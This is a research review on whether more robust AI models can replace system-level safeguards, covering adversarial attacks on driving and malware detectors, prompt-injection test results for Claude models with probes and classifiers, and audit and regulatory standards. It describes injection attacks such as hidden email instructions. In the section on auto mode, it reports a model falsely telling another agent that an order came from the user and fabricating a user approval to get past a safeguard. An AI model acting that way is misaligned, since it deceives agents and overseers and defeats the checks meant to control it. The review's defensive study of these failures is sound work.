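The tracker fills many of the remaining gaps. It starts following an object after a few consecutive detections and drops it only after a longer run of misses, between 5 and 40 frames in the systems tested. If a detector misses the sign in half of all frames, and each miss is independent of the others, it has a 1.6% chance of missing any given six frames in a row and about a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing 40. The simulation removed detections at random in this way. A real camera records nearly the same picture in successive frames, so real misses probably come in clusters, and a real tracker may lose the sign more often.

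Distance matters because the car only has to detect the sign in time to brake. A car that brakes hard from 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. One of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames taken from 15 to 20 metres away, which was enough for the car to stop.

Braking strength also mattered. In a further test at 35 mph, the researchers varied the braking and the tracker's settings but kept the detector and the attack the same. The car stopped in every run when it decelerated at 6 metres per second squared, but at 3.4 it crossed the line in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker. The stopping distance is v²/2a, or about 20 metres for the harder braking and 36 for the gentler. The attack hid the sign in every frame from 35 to 40 metres away, but in only 12% of frames from 20 to 25 metres. A car with strong brakes can therefore start braking at a distance where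 this attack rarely hides the sign.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking. The original attacks in the table caused no violations at the speeds shown. A dash marks a speed at which the car did not stop reliably even without an attack.

| Detector | Sign missed, original attack | Sign missed, redesigned attack | Runs with a violation, redesigned attack, at 25 / 30 / 35 mph |
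|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% / – / – |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% / 100% / – |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% / 80% / 100% |

YOLO v2 had a miss rate of 71.2% and no violations, while YOLO v3 had a slightly lower miss rate of 70.4% but violations in 40% to 100% of runs. So the miss rate averaged over all distances poorly predicts whether the car will stop.

The results for pedestrians are less reassuring. A published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors caused collisions in 47% of runs, and in 82% after the researchers redesigned it. Averaged over three detectors, the original pattern caused collisions in 7% of runs at 25 mph, 53% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph. Driving at 25 mph instead of 35 therefore cut collisions by a factor of 12 without any change to the network.

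### Commercial cars that remember signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the same three kinds of stop-sign attack on four recent cars from popular brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they built the stickers against two public detectors and hoped the attacks would transfer to the cars. They also attacked speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector. They drove past each attacked sign three times at 5 mph.

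The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. Overall, attacks succeeded in 6.67% of runs, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models. However, each combination was run only three times, and an attack that works 60% of the time has a 6% chance of failing three times in a row.

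Three of the four cars kept signs in memory for longer than a typical tracker, which drops an object within three seconds. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. The three cars treated the sign as present until they had passed that place.

Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a sign is in view for four seconds, and the car has one independent chance each second to detect and store it. If an attack works with probability x in any one second, it hides a real sign only by working in all four seconds, which has probability x⁴, but it plants a false sign by working at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)⁴.

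| Chance that the attack works in one second | Chance of hiding a real sign | Chance of planting a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 6% | 94% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 34% |

In the same example, a more robust network that lowered the attack's chance of success per second from 50% to 10% would reduce hidden signs by a factor of 625, but false signs by a factor of only 2.7. A false sign also stays in memory until the car has passed its supposed position. Both effects are smaller if the same sticker tends to work, or fail, in all four seconds.

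Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to measured attacks, averaging over several speeds and memory settings. The table gives results for attackers with full knowledge of the detector.

| Hiding attack | Average share of frames in which the detector missed the sign | Calculated success against a system with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
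| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The work behind SIB also includes an attack that plants false stop signs. It succeeded in about a third as many frames as the hiding attack, but its calculated success against a system with memory is 87.6%. An engineer who ranked the two by their effect on the detector would therefore prioritize the hiding attack, even though it is the lesser threat to the whole system.

Memory probably doesn't explain every failed attack on the commercial cars. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the only car the stickers fooled had memory. The manufacturers' networks may differ too much from the public detectors for most of the stickers to transfer. Either way, the tests give little reason to think these networks are robust to an attacker who can study them directly.

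### Errors that the rest of the system passes on

Tracking and memory compensate for detections that come and go, but not for a false detection that stays consistent. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated two cars that share sensor data, one of which falsified its own position by no more than half a metre. This made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the second car's path. The second car had a complete closed-loop system of perception, tracking, prediction and cruise control, but it still braked without cause on 9 of 12 roads where it had driven normally before.

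Redundant sensors can also fail together. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe an attack in which neither the camera nor the lidar detected a 3D-printed traffic cone, and the car hit it. Another attack, SlowTrack, overloaded the perception software by filling the image with false objects, and caused crashes in 95% of attempts. A robustness certificate would not help against SlowTrack, because it does not cover how long the prediction takes.

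### A malware detector in three stages

Antivirus products also combine several layers, but their makers rarely publish the details. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built an open system that resembles these products, described in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026). It first checks each file against signatures (byte patterns of known malware) and a list of known harmless programs. A static model then examines the file without running it. Finally, a dynamic model judges what the program does in an emulator that imitates a Windows computer.

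In the standard version, every file that the static model classifies as harmless still goes to the emulator. This takes more than four seconds per file on average, because most harmless programs pass through every stage. To save time, the researchers let the static model clear a file immediately if its estimated probability of being malware was low enough. In some versions, they also trained the later stages only on files that the earlier stages had passed on to them. They compared 37 configurations, all tuned to raise false alarms on about 1% of harmless files.

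The filtered systems were about ten times as fast as the standard one, and the version that was quickest to train still detected about 96% of malware among ordinary files. But when the researchers disguised 700 malware files without changing what they do, the standard system was the most robust against nearly every type of attacker. The versions that filtered both the training data and the incoming files were the least robust. The best of these detected less malware than the standard system, but the average loss was under 10%.

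The early exit weakens the system because it lets a file skip the last stage. Suppose the signatures miss 25% of attacks, the static model misses 40% of those, and the dynamic model misses half of what remains. In the standard system, 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5% of attacks get through. Now suppose that three-quarters of the attacks that get past the static model look harmless enough to exit early. The same 10% of all attacks get past the static model, but 7.5% now skip the dynamic model, which misses half of the remaining 2.5%. In total, 8.75% of attacks get through, even though the static model makes no more mistakes than before.

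Training on filtered data further weakened detection. With the most aggressive filter, the dynamic model was trained on 3,373 reports of program behaviour instead of 67,611, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that had passed the first two stages.

The signatures, by contrast, correctly settled only about 13% of ordinary test files but stopped about 75% of attacks in the standard system. Their share of attacks stopped fell to about 25% once the attackers knew the signatures and avoided triggering them. If these shares also apply to attacks that would fool the later stages, those stages would have to become four times as robust to replace secret signatures, but only a third more robust to replace disclosed ones.

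Real attackers could do better than the attacks in these tests, because none of those attacks targeted the dynamic model, and the researchers optimised them against the early stages or a substitute rather than the complete system. Even when the detector caught the attacks, they slowed it down by causing it to send more files to the emulator.

### Driving tests that change the network

These experiments vary the attack, the brakes or the arrangement of the stages. The malware study also changed the models' training data, but to save computation rather than to make them robust. The experiments therefore show how much the rest of a system can compensate for a weak network, but not how much a robust-by-design network would add. Tests of robust networks often leave out the vehicle, as with the LipSSD detector. A few studies, however, put a hardened network into a moving robot or a simulated car.

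Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, trained controllers for a small robot that follows a person from about a metre away. Ordinarily trained controllers performed best in the real world, but an attacker could make them crash the robot. Hardened controllers were provably immune to the attacks covered in training but performed significantly worse in normal use. The strictness of the robustness requirement mattered most. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a hardened controller's average error is at least as large outside the protected regions of input as inside them. This result fits the robot's behaviour but doesn't prove that a hardened controller makes more errors overall than an ordinary one.

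Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) followed up with larger networks and newer training methods in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*. They trained networks to steer a car using recordings from summer and winter, then counted how often the car left the road in 100 simulated drives in each of four conditions. Larger networks and a vision transformer coped better with strong adversarial training than a small network did, but none drove safely after training with the largest budgets. No adversarially trained network could handle autumn or night, which were missing from the training data. Across this and two other robot tasks, the loss of ordinary accuracy was about ten times the gain in robustness.

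The simulated drives counted crashes in normal driving, so they measure how much hardening worsens ordinary driving but not how much it helps under attack. The networks were small, with at most 7.7 million weights, and adversarial training now reduces accuracy on photographs less than it did then.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closer to the comparison we need in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*. They hardened UniAD and VAD, two networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. In the CARLA driving simulator, they added the same kind of disturbance to the images of the ordinary and hardened versions and compared their driving scores, where higher is better.

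| Network | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Hardened, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.4 | 37.9 | 38.9 |
| VAD | 37.7 | 25.6 | 35.4 |

By these figures, hardening recovered about four-fifths of what VAD lost to the attack. But the paper's text gives the hardened VAD a score of 26.9, which would mean hardening recovered only a tenth. UniAD lost little to the attack, so hardening had little to recover. Tests on recorded data suggested instead that UniAD was the more vulnerable of the two. In those tests, attacks built on an ordinary copy of each network raised UniAD's average planning error from 1.08 to 1.93 metres, and VAD's only from 0.73 to 0.79.

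Zhang and colleagues report no simulator score for the hardened networks when they are not under attack. On recorded data, hardening raised the planning error on clean images from 1.08 to 1.28 metres for UniAD and from 0.73 to 1.08 metres for VAD, so a car that is rarely attacked might drive worse with a hardened network. Without hardening, both networks passed only 14.5% of the emergency-braking tasks even when there was no attack, so they need a separate braking system however well they resist disturbances.

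The clearest improvement comes from training on dangerous traffic situations instead of altered pixels. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) generated scenes in which other vehicles create a hazard the car can still escape, and chose scenes that target each driving network's weaknesses. In closed-loop tests, where the scene responds to the car, this training cut the collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% for the SparseDrive network and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. It largely preserved normal driving. Three rival training sets did better for DiffusionDrive in a test that replays hazards without the scene responding to the car, but they led to more collisions in closed-loop tests.

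Under the rule for replacing a protection, the new training could replace an emergency brake only if the brake prevents fewer than 44% of SparseDrive's collisions, or fewer than 51% of DiffusionDrive's. Any reasonably good emergency brake would prevent more than that, and the retrained networks would still benefit from having one.

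## Deployed AI assistants tested with protections off and on

The driving studies rarely tested both an ordinary and a hardened network with a protection switched off and on. Anthropic publishes a system card with each of its new Claude models, describing the model and its safety tests. Recent cards come closer to a full comparison, reporting how often prompt injections succeed against an older and a newer model, each with the product's protections off and on. If the newer model counts as the robust one, these results fill all four cells of the comparison proposed at the start.

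### A check on what comes in and a check on what goes out

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one email contains hidden instructions to forward last month's internal messages to a stranger. When the agent calls a tool to fetch the emails, a probe inspects the result before the model acts on it and flags any text that looks like an injected instruction. If the probe misses the instructions and the model follows them, a classifier inspects the tool call that would forward the messages and can block it. Many of Anthropic's products run the probes, and a setting called auto mode adds the classifier.

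In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently because they act at different points. This separation should make shared failures rarer, but it doesn't rule them out. For example, a hidden request to send an invoice to "our new accountant" might look like ordinary text when it comes in, and the resulting email might look ordinary when it goes out.

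### Old and new models, protected and unprotected

Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, as agents that worked on code, operated a desktop computer by looking at the screen and clicking, or browsed the web. For coding and computer use, the attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker that the security company Gray Swan trains to improve with experience. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding and 14 computer-use scenarios. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find weaknesses, supplied the browser attacks, with 10 attempts in each of 129 environments.

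The percentages in the table are attack success rates per attempt. The brackets show how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt. The models used extended thinking in all these tests, which means they reasoned at length before acting.

| Setting and protection | Opus 4.8, off | Opus 4.8, on | Opus 5, off | Opus 5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, probes | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
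| Computer use, probes | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser, auto mode | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

In coding, switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the attack success rate by a factor of about 12, while adding the probes cut it by a factor of about 3 with either model. Opus 5 without probes therefore resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8 with them, so by the rule for replacing a protection, it could have replaced the probes. But the probes still stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5. Their conditional miss rate was 30% with Opus 4.8 and 32% with Opus 5, so the attacks that worked on the newer model were hardly any better at evading the probes.

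The probes helped much less with Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. In coding, the attack success rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11. These rates represent only about 36 and 33 successes in 8,000 attempts, so chance could explain much of the difference from Opus 5.

In the browser test, auto mode reduced successful attacks far more than the newer model did. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded 8.5 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. Adding auto mode to Opus 4.8 cut the attack success rate by a factor of about 400, to one success in 1,290 attempts. To match that without auto mode, Opus 5's rate would have to fall by another factor of nearly 50. Anthropic doesn't report the effects of auto mode's two layers, the probes and the classifier, separately for this test. If the probes missed 30% of successful attacks,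 as they did in coding, the classifier must have missed less than 1% of the attacks that got past them. Most of the benefit would then come from the classifier, which checks the agent's actions.

None of the 1,290 attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded with auto mode on. If the attempts were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 0.23%. Ten attempts in the same environment are probably quite similar, so the evidence is weaker than that.

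The probes were least useful in computer use, where they missed 72% of the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.8. In a later run of the same test, 0.18% of attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, with or without probes. This is the best evidence in Anthropic's results that a more robust model has made a protection redundant, but that rate is only five successes in 2,800 attempts. With so few successes, probes that stopped half of the successful attacks could easily appear to have no effect.

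### Protections improve too

Earlier browser results show the effects of better models and better safeguards separately. In November 2025, Anthropic tested several models without safeguards, with the safeguards from the first version of its browser extension, and with improved safeguards. An automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment. The table gives the attacker's success rates per attempt.

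| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Opus 4.5 alone was more robust than Sonnet 4.5 with the old safeguards, so at that point a better model could have replaced them. But Opus 4.5 alone was far less robust than Sonnet 4.5 with the improved safeguards, which missed 18% of the attacks that fooled Opus 4.5, compared with 95% for the old ones. Removing the old safeguards in favor of a better model would therefore have meant losing the benefit of the upgrade. Anthropic still regarded an attack success rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk.

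The attacks and environments were different from those in 2026, so the rates can't be compared, and Opus 4.8's rate of 31.5% doesn't mean it was less robust than Opus 4.5.

Between May and July 2026, the reported success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 with safeguards on fell from 0.5% to 0.08%. The first figure comes from the model's system card, according to VentureBeat, and the second from the July card. Both cards give 31.5% without safeguards, and the model hadn't changed, so stronger safeguards are again the most likely explanation.

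### Attackers who can try again

A success rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. Gray Swan built a benchmark to measure this risk with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition, all of which had worked well across several models, in 28 scenarios. Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 5 without extra safeguards had a success rate of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%.

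If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 0.2% would grow to 3.0% after fifteen attempts. The measured rate is lower, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The difference is larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate rose from 3.1% to 20.0%, compared with the 38% expected if attempts were independent.

Repeated attempts can also get past a protection. In February 2026 results for Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, a single attack on the model while it operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards, so success rates in one setting don't reliably predict those in another.

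If 1,000 agents read the same malicious web page, the attacker gets 1,000 attempts at once. At the July coding rates, about six agents running Opus 5 would follow the page's instructions without probes, and about two would with probes.

### How a safeguard brought back the older model

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported higher attack success rates for Opus 5 with thinking than earlier results had shown. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model, and Fable 5.1 is the version for general use. In the same coding test against the same kind of attacker, 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without probes, compared with 0.56% previously. With probes, 0.39% succeeded, compared with 0.18% previously.

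The main reason is probably a safeguard against a different danger, cyberattacks. Anthropic's products use a classifier to detect requests that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and they pass those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The September tests were the first to include this fallback, and in them Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 and 95% of those meant for Fable 5.1.

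Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. The rate was 9.77% when Opus 4.8 answered in its place, and zero for the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the browser test, attacks also succeeded more often when Opus 4.8 took over, at about 17% compared with about 0.9% when Fable 5.1 handled the attempt alone. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of browser attempts and accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks.

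The classifier reduces misuse by the user but exposes the system to more prompt injection. These figures don't show how well Fable 5.1 would do without the classifier, because it determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered. The requests it sent to Opus 4.8 instead may have contained the most dangerous attacks. On an updated version of Gray Swan's benchmark, the fallback to Opus 4.8 made no noticeable difference. Attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that Opus 4.8 handled and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 handled.

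### A stronger attacker reverses the ranking

Gray Swan also trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. This version used the same 40 coding scenarios and again had 200 attempts at each. The next table gives Anthropic's results per attempt, with thinking on and fallbacks included. The last column estimates the probes' conditional miss rate by dividing the rate with probes by the rate without them.

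| Model | Probes off | Probes on | Estimated miss rate of the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

The step from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 helped far more than the probes against the earlier attacker, but it can have made almost no difference against this one. Even if every attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded, switching to Opus 5 with its fallbacks would have cut the success rate by a factor of only 1.1, while the probes cut it by a factor of five.

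Sonnet 5 is a better example of a robust model. Without probes, it did nearly as well as Opus 5 with them. But the probes stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that fooled Sonnet 5, compared with four-fifths for Opus 5. This resembles the case described earlier, in which hardening removes the conspicuous attacks and leaves those that a monitor also misses. One model is too little evidence for a general rule, especially since the probes stopped about 70% of the earlier attacker's successful attacks on Sonnet 5.

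The probes also looked much less effective when the attacker could keep trying. In each of the 40 scenarios, at least one attack on Opus 5 still succeeded with probes on. Anthropic calls this a stress test and doesn't expect such high rates in practice. The attacker trained on the scenarios it was tested on, while real attackers usually don't know the details of the system. Repeated attempts also make detection more likely.

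### Why the comparisons are hard to interpret

The difference in injection resistance between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can't be attributed to training against injections alone, because the models also differ in general abilities. Anthropic describes the relevant training only in outline. In November 2025, it explained that it put injections into simulated web pages during training and rewarded the model for recognising and refusing them. Unlike Chen and colleagues with Meta-SecAlign, it didn't publish a version of the same model without this training.

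General ability alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. In the July browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attack attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, one of the most capable models at the time, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Targeted training may well account for the difference, but other changes could too.

The tests also favour newer models because the attacks were developed against older ones. Gray Swan trained the original Shade on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against later ones. The September browser attacks began as attacks on Opus 4.7. Some of each generation's apparent gain in robustness could therefore be due to outdated attacks. The cards don't describe any attacker trained to evade the probes, so the protections may look more effective than they would against someone who had studied them.

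Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself, although Gray Swan provides an outside attacker and runs the external benchmark. Gray Swan later discovered that its tests labelled "without thinking" had let the newer models think. In computer use, the July card reported an attack success rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 without thinking. The corrected rate was 3.57%, which reduces Opus 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 from a factor of 16 to less than 2. The corrected run also included fallbacks, but the rate with thinking didn't rise, so the labelling error probably caused most of the increase.

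The injection results also don't include figures for false alarms or completed tasks. A company deciding whether to drop the probes would need to know how many attacks they stop and how much legitimate work they interrupt.

### What other developers publish

Most developers publish much less. VentureBeat compared four companies in the spring of 2026. OpenAI published one robustness score for GPT-5.5, 0.963, down from 0.998 for the previous model. The test used known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, so a newer model isn't always more robust. Google described its Gemini 3 models as more resistant but gave no figure.

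Meta tested protections rather than models, using the AgentDojo test suite. A classifier that detects injected text and a second program that audits the agent's reasoning together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. Under the rule for replacing a protection, a model would have to be ten times as robust to do without them. These figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's because the attacks, settings and measures all differ.

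Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. But when Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A model that resists injected instructions evidently won't always refuse a malicious user. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the smaller Haiku 5.5 had also become more resistant to injection.

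### Whether better models have led developers to remove protections

None of these developers reports removing a protection against prompt injection because a model had become more robust. Anthropic has instead extended its protections. The Decoder described Opus 5 as almost immune to injection in Anthropic's own software, but by September Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, always runs the probes. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that model comes with the safeguards Anthropic built for its most capable models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

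The closest example of a removed protection is a safeguard against misuse. Starting with Opus 5, Anthropic relaxed its cybersecurity classifier so that any user can ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It did this to support defensive work, not because the model had become harder to attack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that general release still required strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards in November.

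VentureBeat notes that companies building their own software on Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's programming interface do not get the product safeguards. Unless they add their own, they face the unprotected rate, which was 31.5% in the browser test.

Auto mode also helps when there is no attacker. While monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model tried to get around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, a second agent refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another agent and falsely told it that the instruction came directly from the user. Auto mode blocked the command. A model that perfectly resisted injected instructions could still behave this way, because the behavior did not depend on an injection.

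In a similar case, a different safeguard required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. Fable 5.1 met the requirement by quoting an approval that the user had never written. The safeguard failed because it relied on the model's own report of what the user had said.

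## What auditors and safety standards accept

A developer who wants to leave out a monitor or a backup because the model is robust usually has to convince someone else, such as an auditor, a customer or a regulator. The main European and international rules set no level of robustness that is guaranteed to be enough. But they require few specific protections, so much depends on the developer's argument for the whole system.

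### What a robustness audit should cover

A robustness test measures how a model or system behaves under a specified disturbance. An auditor judges whether the test results, together with logs and other records, support a particular claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) sets out what any robustness audit should cover.

The researchers found 2,890 publications from 2019 onwards and kept the 74 that met their criteria for relevance and quality. From these they collected passages on how to define, test, document or monitor robustness, grouped similar passages and turned the groups into 43 requirements. They searched for papers that mentioned practitioners and an interview or survey, so they probably missed much of the technical research on proofs and attacks.

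The researchers then invited 1,720 people they found on GitHub and LinkedIn to rate the requirements. They received 128 usable responses, mostly from people new to the field. Among the respondents, 40% had assessed or audited robustness for less than a year and another 41% for one to three years, and 57% were aged 18 to 24.

Survey respondents chose "agree" or "strongly agree" in 81% of all ratings, and at least 71% of respondents supported each requirement. These ratings are weak evidence of priorities, because people rated each requirement separately and never had to choose between them. The survey had no question about whether strong evidence about a model would make monitoring unnecessary.

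Of the respondents, 104 supported automated monitoring and 94 supported robust training methods, the second-lowest result. They did not necessarily prefer monitors to robust models. Several commented that an audit should check whether a method works instead of treating its use as proof. The requirements apply this principle to both training methods and protections around the model. For a protection such as rejecting uncertain outputs, the auditor should compare the system's behaviour before and after the developer adds it, similar to the off/on test proposed at the start.

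Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that evidence about a model cannot by itself establish that the deployed system is robust. Failures can also begin in the data, the preprocessing, other software or the controls on outputs, and spread from one component to another. A sound conclusion can become outdated when the model, its users or the known attacks change, so the requirements include monitoring and reassessment.

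This is convincing for a claim about a whole system, but less decisive for a narrow claim, such as that a robust image encoder makes a particular noise filter unnecessary. Testing the system with the filter on and off could support that narrow claim, provided the filter serves no other purpose.

Some respondents wanted lighter requirements for low-risk systems. That would allow a developer to omit protections when a failure would do little harm, whether or not the model is robust. Two others pointed out that the list overlooked models and services from outside suppliers, so the researchers added a 44th requirement, that auditors state how limited access to such components restricts their conclusions. Respondents did not rate this addition. A company that rents its model from another developer may therefore struggle to justify removing its own protections. Nobody has yet tested how well the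 requirements work in real audits.

### The EU AI Act

The robustness duty in Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, but it doesn't apply yet. It covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk (*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). According to the National Law Review, the obligations for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, were due to start on 2 August 2026.

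In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Most systems on the market by then won't have to comply unless their designs change significantly.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and developers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which may include backups and fail-safe plans. The word "may" makes redundancy optional, so a developer could in principle rely on a robust model instead. Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions a mechanism for safely interrupting operation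 only as an example.

The Act's wording on attacks is a stronger reason for monitoring. Where appropriate, developers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. Adversarial training can help prevent an attack from succeeding, but a model that resists an attack doesn't necessarily detect it. Other articles require automatic logs and human oversight, however robust the model is.

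Article 15 sets no perturbation budget or minimum score, and it doesn't specify what counts as proof. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the coming European standards are expected to set out how developers can comply. Until those standards are published, the conclusion that a certificate or a good benchmark score could replace a backup is an inference from the word "may", and a regulator could disagree.

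### International standards

International standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which can produce certificates. The series can make evidence about models easier to compare, but it doesn't determine which protections the surrounding system needs.

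ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a voluntary specification for AI in the safety-related functions of road vehicles. Following it requires an assurance argument, which links a safety claim to its supporting evidence. That evidence can include tests of the network, but the argument also has to cover the network's role in the vehicle and any protective measures around the network. Better evidence about the network could support an argument for fewer such measures, but there is no fixed amount of evidence that replaces a given measure.

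ISO 26262, the older standard for the safety of car electronics, lets engineers trade component quality against redundancy. They can assign a requirement of the strictest class, D, either to one component developed to class D or to two sufficiently independent components developed to class B. It is hard to show that a neural network meets class D on its own, because engineers can't trace its weights to a specification as they can with ordinary code.

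Dong and colleagues suggest setting the overall safety target by comparison with human performance or a system that doesn't use machine learning. Engineers then break the target down into requirements for each component. A more reliable classifier could therefore leave less for the other components to do, but only if the evidence for its reliability is strong enough.

### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning that assists or works with people. In 2026, it opened a consultation on a new version that also covers advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. Neither document is binding. EASA made its first regulatory proposal on AI only in late 2025, as AIN reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Article 15 of the AI Act affects aviation indirectly, because the July regulation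 requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence that EASA asks for in its current guidance. This includes a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data, verification against formal requirements, and stable behaviour in all intended operating conditions, including rare cases. EASA also acknowledges in the guidance that the usual statistical limits are typically too loose for large networks.

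EASA comes closer than the other bodies to directly answering how far training and architecture can replace system-level protection. Under its guidance, the applicant decides whether the evidence about the model is sufficient or the remaining risk calls for an additional layer of protection. Strong evidence could therefore make that layer unnecessary, but the applicant has to justify the decision for the particular system.

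So far, such evidence has been easier to produce for less critical functions. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional aviation assurance only up to level C, the middle of five levels, and only for some applications, such as recognising runway signs.

### A collision-avoidance network with a safety net

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Once a second, it uses the positions and movements of two aircraft to look up an instruction in a set of tables. For horizontal avoidance, the tables give either a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or a message that there is no conflict. The tables need at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight computer may have only 512 MB. A neural network can reproduce the tables in much less space, but it makes mistakes.

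*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) therefore combined neural networks with a safety net made of selected parts of the original tables. The researchers divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes, each covering a small range of distances and angles. They then used verification programs to try to prove, for each box, that the network could give only instructions consistent with the tables. If the proof failed, the corresponding part of the tables went into the safety net. In flight, a check module first looks for the current situation in the safety net and uses the network only if it isn't there.

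In this design, a proof about the model replaces the backup for each box it covers. The proof is stronger than an ordinary certificate because the tables also supply the right answer. The best two designs needed 122 and 218 MB for the networks but only 162 and 39 kB for the safety nets. However, the system still needs the check module, and the proofs covered only fixed aircraft speeds. Damour and colleagues also compared the new system with the original in simulated encounters, because they didn't want the safety case to depend only on agreement with the tables.

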